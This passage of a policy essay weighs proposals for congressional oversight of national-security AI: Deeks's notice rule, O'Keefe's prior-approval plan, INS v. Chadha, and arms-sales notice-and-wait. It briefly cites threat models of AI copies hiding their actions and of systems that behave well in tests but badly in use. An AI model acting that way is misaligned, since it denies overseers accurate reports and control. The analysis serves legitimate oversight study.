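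Deeks's design can answer part of this objection. Covert actions can also run continuously, and the statute requires notice of the program and any significant changes to it. Reagan's 1981 Nicaragua finding covered an operation that lasted for years, and nobody expected a separate notice for each attack. Deeks would likewise require continuing reports after the first notice. The harder problem is that an AI model may change every week, whereas a rebel army usually takes months to change.

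Patel also asked what members should receive. The government could give them a system's inputs, its outputs, an inventory of both, or simulations of how it behaves. She doubted that members and their staffs had the expertise to evaluate this material. Deeks herself writes in the book that Congress was "woefully undereducated about AI," at least before mid-2023, and that many executive branch officials admitted they did not understand basic AI concepts either. The president might therefore sign a determination that neither he nor its readers in Congress fully understood.

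The proposed joint committee could help because its permanent staff could learn the technology and stay when members left. The committee would avoid Senator Rockefeller's position only if its staff had access to classified test results. President Biden's October 2024 memorandum on national security AI required agencies to keep annual inventories of their high-impact systems, and Patel suggests that agencies also publish unclassified summaries. Outside experts could then point out problems that a small committee staff might miss.

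Expert advice will not help much if members of Congress do not want to act. Patel credits Deeks with recognizing that Congress may have little interest in oversight because both parties see AI as central to competition with China. In the interview, Deeks conceded that if China were leaping ahead, Congress "may not choose to act."

Members of Congress care about military AI, but they disagree about what is wrong with it. At a House roundtable in April 2026, Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, raised concerns about the administration's use of AI in the war with Iran. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, worried that a model might stop US forces from taking lethal action because it judged the action immoral. AP's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) also quotes Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, who had no faith in Congress to put "common sense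 guardrails in place."

A letter from two House Democrats in October 2026 shows how much they must now rely on the press. Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on the Judiciary and Oversight committees, asked Trump for a closed briefing on his use of AI chatbots. They had read that he spent hours talking to Grok, Elon Musk's AI assistant, in December 2025 and asked it how Venezuelans would respond to the capture of President Maduro. Wilkinson (2026), in *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, reports that they also cited two military incidents as examples of AI misuse. One was a strike on an Iranian elementary school that killed 123 children, and the other was a near miss in which the military prepared to intercept a misidentified ship.

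If AI errors contributed to those incidents and the president had signed determinations for the systems involved, Deeks's proposed duty to report significant failures should have required officials to tell Congress without waiting for a letter. Officials could still blame the people who used the system instead of reporting an AI failure. Her proposal would probably not have covered Trump's conversations with Grok, because a president who asks a chatbot for advice has not clearly authorized an agency to use a high-risk tool.

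Under Deeks's proposal, the president would have to sign the determination and lawyers would have to review the system even if no committee member read the notice. The proposal therefore depends less on an active Congress than a notice requirement alone would, though it can't make members care about what they learn.

### One model, three jobs

A hypothetical case shows where the proposal would change current law. Suppose the government buys one AI model and runs it as agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. The agents take 10,000 actions a day in each job, and the supplier updates the model every week.

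In the first job, the CIA uses the agents to run fake social media accounts in a foreign country. The agents pose as local citizens and try to turn voters against the ruling party. This is already a covert action, so the president must sign a finding and, normally, notify Congress before the accounts start posting. One broad finding could cover every message, and it would not have to mention that software was writing them.

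Deeks's proposed law might add nothing here, because it exempts uses that existing reporting statutes already cover. Congress could fix this by exempting an operation only if the notice required by those statutes described the AI system. The exemption also affects her proposed ban on influencing US politics. If the accounts posted in Spanish, many Americans might read and share the messages. The ban could stop that only if it also applied to covert action.

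If the military ran the same accounts, the Pentagon could argue that they were a clandestine cyber operation, which needs no finding. The defense committees might not hear about them until a quarterly briefing, by which time the accounts could have taken as many as 900,000 actions.

In the second job, the military uses the model in an acknowledged war to study drone footage and recommend targets, which officers approve. This use is probably not a covert action, since attacks that a commander directs in an open war should qualify as traditional military activities. Because officers approve each target, the Pentagon could also argue that the system is not an autonomous weapon and needs no senior review under its directive. Deeks's law would probably make the largest difference here. A system that recommends whom to bomb clearly poses a significant risk of loss of life, so the president would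 need to sign a determination.

In the third job, the agents search Americans' travel, bank and telephone records for people who might be working for a foreign government. The covert action statute does not apply, because the searches are not meant to influence conditions abroad. If an intelligence agency runs them, it must keep the intelligence committees informed under section 3092 of the U.S. Code, *Reporting of intelligence activities other than covert actions*. The Congressional Research Service points out, however, that the agency itself determines what it must report. The reporting guidelines include new collection techniques that depart significantly from earlier practice, but the agency could say that it was only analyzing records it already had. Notice is generally due within 14 days after the agency makes a final decision that an activity is reportable, so an agency that never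 makes that decision might never face a deadline.

Trump's June 2026 memorandum bans the use of advanced AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" on US citizens, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. Officials who believed they had legal authority for the searches could still run them. Deeks's proposal would cover the model if Congress followed her examples and the model's matches led directly to prosecutions. If Congress enacted only her general test, the proposal might not cover the searches.

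| Job | Covert action? | What Congress would normally hear now | What Deeks's law would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence accounts abroad, run by the CIA | Yes | A finding before the operation starts, which need not mention AI | Perhaps nothing, because another reporting law applies |
| Recommending military targets | Probably not | Reports on the war, which need not mention the model | A presidential determination and notice after signing |
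| Searching domestic records | No | A report if an intelligence agency considers the search significant | A determination if tools that lead to prosecution count as high-risk |

### What should trigger a notice

Under the proposal in Deeks's article, the president's signature would trigger the first notice to Congress, and significant failures or changes would trigger later reports. The article does not explain how officials should count changes in a system that changes continuously, and the count would depend heavily on the rule Congress chooses.

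Over a year in one of the three jobs, the agents take 3.65 million actions, and the supplier issues 52 updates after the model goes into service. For this example, we assume that four of the updates substantially change what the agents can do or how often they make mistakes, that officials expand the mission twice, and that one action in 100,000 goes seriously wrong.

| What triggers a notice | Notices in a year | How a different reading changes the count |
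|---|---|---|
| Each action | 3,650,000 | Officials could treat a whole day's work as one action, giving 365 |
| Each significant change | 6 | None if officials call every change minor; 54 if every update counts |
| Each deployment | 1 | 53 if each updated version is a new deployment |
| Each serious failure | About 36 | Far fewer if officials blame human operators |

Notifying Congress of every action would be useless. If the Gang of Eight divided a day's notices equally and spent one minute on each, each member would need almost 21 hours to read their share. A complete log that committee staff could search after something went wrong would make more sense.

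Single actions matter more in some jobs than others, though. A bad target recommendation can kill dozens of people, while one fake post among thousands may have no effect. Congress could require notice only when officers approve a recommended target, but if they approved 20 a day, it would still receive 7,300 notices a year. Members would probably learn more from a regular summary of strikes, errors and civilian deaths.

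A rule based on deployment gives Congress information when it is most useful, provided that notice comes before the first use. Members could ask for test results, or insist on a smaller trial, before anyone came to depend on the system. But Congress would not learn from one notice what happened afterward. Officials could also describe the model as a single government platform and claim that one deployment covered the fake accounts, the targeting and the domestic searches. To prevent this, the law would have to treat each new mission and each new agency as a separate deployment.

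Requiring notice of significant changes suits continuous operations best, and covert action law already does this. But it also gives officials the most room to avoid reporting. In 1984 the CIA and the Senate committee disagreed over whether mining Nicaragua's harbors required separate notice. Officials could call a software update routine much more easily than the mining of a harbor.

Small changes can also add up. Suppose the targeting model wrongly identifies 2 percent of sites when the president signs the determination, and each weekly update raises that rate by a tenth of a percentage point. No single update looks important, but after a year the model gets 7.2 percent wrong, more than three times the original rate. Congress could require the agency to run the same tests on every update, compare it with the version last reported, and give notice once the total change passes a fixed limit.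 S. 4113 also requires notice of substantial changes to an autonomous weapon, but sets no numerical limit.

A failure can also trigger notice to Congress. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* describes a bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, that would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and relevant committees after it received a report of a serious AI incident. A similar rule for national security would direct members' attention to actual harm. But someone must first detect the failure. A bombed school is easier to detect than a records search that wrongly marks an innocent person as suspicious, because that person may never learn why investigators took an interest.

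The length of Deeks's "short period" also matters. The agents could take 20,000 actions before Congress heard about them under a 48-hour deadline, and 140,000 under a 14-day deadline. In 14 days the supplier would also have updated the model twice, so the notice might describe software the agency no longer used.

No single trigger works well for all three jobs, but Congress could combine several. It could require prior notice of each new mission, notice when accumulated changes pass a limit, prompt reports of serious failures and a quarterly summary. In the invented year, these rules would produce about 47 documents for each job, or nearly one a week. That is probably manageable for a permanent committee staff but not for eight busy leaders without expert help. Even then, the agents could start work as soon as the president had signed the determination and notified Congress, whether or not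 anyone had read the notice.

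## The proposal for congressional approval before AI is deployed

Under Deeks's proposal, an AI system can start work once the president has signed a determination, even if every member of Congress objects. Cullen O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, proposed a stricter rule. The executive branch could use advanced AI in the fields most open to abuse only if Congress first passed a law allowing it.

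### How approval would work

Congress would first pass a general statute naming "Protected Use Cases," the fields of government where it wants this extra control, and banning specified types of AI from them by default. O'Keefe suggests four candidates: criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence work, and military deployments inside the United States. Congress could exempt many other agencies entirely. O'Keefe compares the ban to the Posse Comitatus Act, which keeps the regular military out of domestic law enforcement unless the Constitution or Congress expressly authorizes it.

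The statute would give agencies advance approval to use narrow AI, meaning roughly systems built for a limited kind of task, because O'Keefe doubts that these would displace enough civil servants to be destabilizing. Advance approval would also cover developing and testing any system, since agencies cannot describe to Congress something they have not been allowed to build. He would give them a generous budget for prototypes, partly so that suppliers would take part despite the risk of Congress refusing approval.

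When a system was ready, the president would send Congress a detailed proposal. It would include

- a technical description of the system, including its AI models and safeguards;
- the results of testing;
- the uses that the government would permit and prohibit;
- the people who could operate it;
- the means by which others could oversee it; and
- the changes that an agency could make later without asking again.

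The executive branch and Congress would negotiate the terms, and Congress could amend them before voting on an ordinary bill. It might allow security fixes but forbid the agency to adapt the software for a riskier job. It could also start with a small deployment, require regular reports, set an expiry date, or provide that breaking any safeguard would void the approval. The law would lift the ban only for the deployment it approved.

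Federal employees who willfully used an unapproved system would face civil and criminal penalties, as would suppliers who willfully helped them. O'Keefe models this on the Antideficiency Act, which forbids federal employees to spend more than Congress has appropriated. These penalties, which the covert action statute lacks, would give contractors and budget officers a personal reason to ask to see the law approving a system before switching it on. But the Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute, and a president could pardon anyone convicted.

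The plan is stricter than Deeks's but covers different uses of AI. It would stop an agency from using AI agents to search Americans' bank and travel records until Congress approved the system. It would not affect a model that recommends bombing targets abroad, or one that runs fake social media accounts for the CIA in a foreign country, unless Congress added those fields to the list.

### The argument for asking Congress first

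O'Keefe's argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Human officials restrain a president, because they have their own values and a duty to obey the law.
2. AI could replace those officials on a large scale, and the government could build it to obey every order.
3. Congress cannot write rules in advance for all the choices involved in designing and using such systems.
4. Congress can judge a particular system more easily than it can foresee all those choices.
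5. Congress should therefore examine and approve individual systems before the government uses them for its most dangerous work.

Soldiers and civil servants lack many of the president's legal protections, so they risk punishment for carrying out an unlawful order. The 2004 dispute over the NSA's surveillance program supports O'Keefe, since officials ready to resign got the program changed. There is also plenty of evidence against him. Reagan's NSC staff worked around the ban on aid to the Contras, and CIA officers destroyed interrogation tapes. Still, even an unreliable human check has some value, because a president planning something illegal cannot be sure which official will refuse or call a reporter.

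An AI system would not fear prison or suffer a crisis of conscience. O'Keefe adds that many copies could act together at superhuman speed and hide what they had done. One corrupt official can do only limited damage, but a single AI system might eventually do the work of a whole bureaucracy. Its design would then matter at least as much as the choice of a department head, whom the Senate must confirm.

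This part of the argument is a forecast, and developers choose how obedient to make a system. They train many models to refuse some requests, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that a supplier may also insist on limits in its contract. Software can also keep a more complete record of its actions than human staff can. But a government that wanted an obedient system could look for a more cooperative supplier or build its own, and officials could turn off the record-keeping. O'Keefe's argument for checking requires only that such a system be possible.

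He had previously argued that the government should use AI designed to follow the law. He still supports that but thinks it is insufficient, because a clever system could exploit legal loopholes. AI companies have the same difficulty. Their written instructions for models contain some absolute prohibitions, such as one on serious help with biological weapons, but otherwise rely partly on something like good character, which Congress could not easily define in a statute.

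Congress often handles gaps in a law by setting a general standard and letting courts apply it. A skeptic could suggest doing the same here, but that works poorly for secret systems, whose targets may never learn that they have grounds to sue. A better objection is that the law approving a system would have gaps too, because members could not foresee everything its operators would ask of it months later. Reports and expiry dates would help, but only if someone in Congress kept paying attention.

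O'Keefe thinks members could assess an AI system much as senators assess a nominee, by looking at its past conduct and disposition without first defining good character. The comparison is appealing, but it overstates how well Congress could judge a system. The executive branch would supply many of the tests, and the CIA's 2007 testimony on interrogation shows that even a fully briefed committee can receive a false account. A system might also behave well in tests and badly in use. Still, asking how often one system flags innocent people is easier than writing a rule for every system an agency might buy.

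His main example is a hypothetical system that combines purchased data, security camera footage, intelligence and mortgage applications to find possible crimes. It then obtains warrants for more information and decides whom to recommend for prosecution. The system might catch thousands of criminals, but a malicious government could use it to examine political opponents while ignoring allies. He wants Congress to act beforehand because defendants find it very hard to prove selective prosecution in court, so a remedy after the fact would be weak. Before approving such a system, Congress could require a permanent record of who chose its targets and regular checks on whether it treated both parties' supporters alike.

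### Gridlock, partisanship, secrecy and urgency

The objection O'Keefe finds perhaps most compelling is that Congress is unpopular and often gridlocked, and he would ask it to form detailed views on technical questions. If it failed to do so, the government might lose useful tools.

O'Keefe replies that he can hardly imagine automating the executive branch without disaster unless Congress oversees it more aggressively. He also notes that early Congresses set the number of soldiers and even their daily rations, and that modern ones are closely involved in buying major weapons. These precedents show that Congress can control details. But a fighter jet stays in service for decades, while an AI model could be obsolete before a bill reached the president. O'Keefe proposes no deadline for a vote, so a committee chair could block a useful system by ignoring it. Requiring a vote within a fixed period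 would reduce this problem.

Congress could also approve AI uses too broadly. O'Keefe acknowledges that a statute cannot dictate how specific future approvals must be. A later Congress could permit all uses of AI in criminal investigations with one sentence in a long spending bill.

Partisanship makes both failures more likely. The president's party might approve whatever he asked for, while an opposition majority might refuse just to oppose him. O'Keefe would create a Congressional AI Research Office (CAIRO) with separate majority and minority staffs, plus some shared nonpartisan staff, rather than try to take party politics out of the process. The majority would get more money, but the minority would have significant protections.

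The office would partly revive the Office of Technology Assessment, a defunct agency that advised Congress on new technologies. Its experts would run some tests and check the quality of those run by agencies and outside groups. Members of Congress could try prototypes in a secure setting. O'Keefe wants a body that Congress alone controls because he thinks Congress should not depend on executive branch experts to judge the executive branch's own systems.

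Such an office would have helped Senator Rockefeller, who could not consult a technician about the NSA program in 2003. It would be useful even without an approval rule, because members who receive notice need the same expertise. But expert advice would not persuade a loyal majority to vote against its president. O'Keefe himself thinks these resources are unlikely to "wake Congress from its current slumber."

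He would have the office use staff with security clearances and secure computers for secret systems. He does not explain how Congress would pass a public law about a system whose existence was classified. Congress could put the details in a classified annex, as it did in 1982 when it limited CIA spending on Nicaragua. Most members would then probably vote on terms they had not read, and the public could not tell what Congress had approved.

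O'Keefe's article contains no emergency exception. Agencies could have a system developed and tested by the time Congress voted, but the vote might take months. A delay that long could lead to deaths after a terrorist attack, when the government might want AI to help find the attackers, though it seldom would in a fraud investigation. Congress would probably insist on an emergency exception, and its drafters would have to keep presidents from using it routinely.

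### Why a committee cannot hold the second lock

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) rules out letting the intelligence committees approve a system. Committee approval would be quicker, since the committees already handle secrets and could vote in a day.

Jagdish Rai Chadha had overstayed his student visa, and an immigration judge allowed him to remain in the United States. The House reversed that decision in 1975 under a statute that let either chamber overturn such decisions alone. The Supreme Court held, by 7 votes to 2, that the House had exercised legislative power. The Constitution therefore required both chambers to pass the measure and present it to the president to sign or veto.

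The Court found only four powers that one chamber could use alone with the force of law. The House can impeach officials, and the Senate can try impeachments, confirm appointments and approve treaties. O'Keefe compares congressional approval of AI to "advice and consent," the Senate's role in appointments. The Constitution lets the Senate reject a proposed attorney general without the House, but it gives the Senate no similar power over the software the attorney general uses.

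The decision affected far more than immigration. Powell (1983), in *INS v. Chadha*, agreed with the result but noted that Congress had put such vetoes in hundreds of statutes since the 1930s. Justice Byron White argued in dissent that modern government needed more flexibility, according to Teaching American History's *Immigration and Naturalization Service v. Chadha*. After the ruling, Congress could still require an agency to notify a committee of a plan and wait before acting, but could not make the committee's consent a legal condition of going ahead.

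O'Keefe's plan avoids this problem because the original statute contains the ban. If Congress declines to approve a system, the ban stays in place and Congress does not need to pass anything. Congress used the same method in the second Boland amendment, and the House kept military aid to the Contras frozen in 1985 by refusing to vote for it.

The president needs many more votes in Congress to use a system if it requires approval in advance. If Congress must pass a law to stop him, he can veto it and, if every member votes, needs only 34 senators or 146 representatives to sustain the veto. If Congress must pass a law to permit the system, he needs majorities in both chambers. The harder task is enacting the general ban, because that too requires the president's signature or two-thirds of each chamber.

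### Fifteen or thirty days: the arms sales model

Congress has tried a middle course with weapons sold to other countries. Under the notice-and-wait rule in the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, the executive branch must formally notify Congress of a large sale and then wait before completing it. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2026) explains that the wait is normally 30 calendar days, or 15 for NATO members and five other close partners, including Israel and Japan. For most countries, the rule applies to major defense equipment worth at least $14 million and to other defense articles or services worth at least $50 million.

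During the waiting period, Congress can pass a joint resolution of disapproval. In the Senate, supporters can force the resolution out of committee after a few days, and the rules limit debate to ten hours, so opponents cannot delay it indefinitely. Supporters in the House have no similar way to force it out of committee. The waiting period continues while Congress is in recess.

The procedure was stronger when Congress created it in 1974, because the two chambers could block a sale by concurrent resolution. After *Chadha*, Congress replaced this with a joint resolution, which the president can veto. The Congressional Research Service's *Fact Sheet* (2024) counted 171 concurrent and 127 joint resolutions of disapproval by December 2024. Only one of the 298 became law, and it led Reagan to postpone a sale to Jordan in 1985. The agency concludes that Congress has never blocked a sale with a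 joint resolution of disapproval.

In 1986 Congress came close to blocking President Reagan's proposed sale of missiles to Saudi Arabia. The Senate voted against the sale 73 to 22, and the House 356 to 62. Reagan vetoed the resolution but removed the Stinger antiaircraft missiles, the most controversial part of the package. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2024), the Senate then voted 66 to 34 to override him, one vote short of two-thirds, and the rest of the sale went ahead. Without a waiting period, members would have had less chance to get the Stingers removed.

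More recent attempts have achieved less. In April 2026 the Senate refused to advance resolutions to block sales of bulldozers (40 to 59) and bombs (36 to 63) to Israel, according to Roll Call's *Sanders’ effort to block arms sales to Israel falls short in Senate* (2026).

Much of Congress's influence over arms sales comes before formal notice, through a custom that began in 1976. The State Department informally shows the two foreign affairs committees a proposed sale, generally 20 to 40 days before formal notice, and usually holds off if a senior member objects. No law requires this. The Stimson Center's *Eroding What’s Left of Congressional Arms Transfer Oversight* criticized the Trump administration for overriding such holds twice in 2025.

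### When every sale is urgent

The president can skip the waiting period by declaring that an emergency requires an immediate sale. He must give Congress a detailed justification but does not need Congress to accept it. *Made in the U.S.A* (Giroti, 2026) counts three such waivers before 2019, but the Congressional Research Service's list of earlier buyers suggests there may have been more. Since then, administrations of both parties have used the power for sales of very different sizes.

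| Date of waiver | Buyers | What the waiver covered |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Jordan | 22 transfers worth over $8 billion |
| April 2022, April and May 2024 | Ukraine | Ammunition, missile system support and rocket launchers |
| December 2023 | Israel | Tank and artillery ammunition, in two sales |
| February–March 2025 | Israel | About $4 billion of munitions |
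| March 6, 2026 | Israel | Nearly $660 million of bombs |
| Later in March 2026 | The United Arab Emirates, Kuwait, Jordan | At least $16.5 billion; $23 billion by another count |
| May 2026 | Israel, Qatar, Kuwait, the United Arab Emirates | Over $8.6 billion |

In 2019 Congress passed three resolutions against the sales, but Trump vetoed them and the Senate failed to override the vetoes. The Arms Control Association (2025) reported the $4 billion declaration, which Secretary of State Rubio signed. Responsible Statecraft gave the lower total for the Gulf sales in March 2026, and Mediaite's *Trump Admin Uses Wartime Powers to Sidestep Congress* gave the higher one. The Express Tribune's *US bypasses congressional review for military sales of $8.6b* covered the May waiver.

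Rubio had a serious argument in March 2026, when Iran was attacking some of the buyers. But only one of the dozen sales to Gulf states and Jordan included equipment ready for immediate export, according to the office of Rep. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Responsible Statecraft found that manufacturers often had not yet built the weapons. A 30-day review may delay the start of production, but that matters little for a missile that will take years to deliver.

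The waiver also weakens the informal process, because an administration has less reason to bargain with a committee when it can avoid the review that follows. In September 2026 Meeks placed a hold on a plan to sell Israel 40,000 bombs weighing 2,000 pounds each, for $2.8 billion. The Los Angeles Times' *Top Democrat places hold on Trump administration’s plan to sell heavy bombs* (2026) noted that the hold would probably not affect the sale, because Rubio could declare another emergency.

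Giroti would have Congress reverse the rule for the riskiest arms sales, so that they could proceed only with a joint resolution of approval. Two bills introduced in 2021 included this requirement. O'Keefe's plan would apply the same requirement to AI. The effect of either proposal would depend heavily on its exceptions.

A 30-day wait would still be better than notice alone for AI. If a system took 10,000 actions a day, the wait would postpone its first 300,000 actions and give committee staff time to examine the test results. But officials could claim an emergency more convincingly for an AI system, which they can start within minutes, than for missiles that haven't been built. Congress could limit an emergency waiver to a few days and require a vote to extend it.

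Updates would also need a special rule. Under the arms sales law, if the government improves a weapon beyond what it described to Congress, it must report the change at least 45 days before delivery, and large upgrades need a new formal notice. But a supplier that updated its AI model every week would release another six updates during a 45-day wait. A workable rule for AI would apply the wait only once measured changes to the model passed a fixed limit.

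### Freezing funds and setting expiry dates

Congress could also strengthen notice by controlling when money becomes available or when permission ends. The table compares these designs when the president wants to use an AI system and no emergency exception applies.

| Design | If Congress does nothing | How Congress can stop the system |
|---|---|---|
| Bare notice | The system runs, perhaps before notice arrives | Pass a law, over a veto if necessary |
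| Notice and a 30-day wait | The system starts after 30 days | Pass a law, preferably during the wait |
| No funds until notice arrives | The system starts once the committees have notice | Pass a law, over a veto if necessary |
| Permission expires after a year | The system runs for a year | Pass a law sooner, or decline to renew |
| Prior approval | The system never starts | Decline to approve |

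A funding condition would bar an agency from spending anything on a covered system until named committees had received notice. Current covert action law applies a similar rule to the CIA's contingency reserve, but for other money it requires only a finding. If the condition covered all funds, a president who delayed notice would also delay his own program. Congress and the White House would not need to argue over what "timely" notice meant, as they did for years after the Iran arms sales. Officials who released the money early could face penalties under the Antideficiency Act.

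*Chadha* should not prevent this, because the executive branch would release the money by sending a notice, without needing a committee's approval. The president might still object. In 1989 William Barr called a similar limit on the contingency reserve an unconstitutional condition on presidential power.

A freeze on funds would be harder to apply to software than to weapons. An agency that already pays for an AI model may be able to move it from summarizing documents to searching bank records at almost no extra cost. The freeze would therefore have to cover staff time and computing as well as new contracts. Once the notice arrived, the agency could spend the money even if everyone notified objected.

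An expiry date gives Congress more power if only a new law can extend the permission. The president could start the system after giving notice, but would need majorities in both chambers to keep it running past the first year. By then, members would have a year of real results to judge, including errors that testing had missed. If the president could renew the permission alone, as he can renew limits on who learns of a covert action, the expiry date would add paperwork but give Congress little more power.

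The war with Iran showed that officials can weaken the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit by disputing when hostilities ended. They could similarly claim that an updated AI model is a new system with a new deadline. Congress could prevent this by applying the deadline to the mission, whichever model is used, and by ending funding for the mission's AI on the same day.

Even with a clear deadline for renewal, Congress might not have a real choice by the time it arrives. If an agency had used AI to review criminal cases for a year, it might have dismissed or reassigned the staff who used to review them. Members of Congress who disliked the system would then have to renew it or let cases pile up. To keep the option of refusing, Congress would have to require the agency to retain enough trained staff to take the work back.
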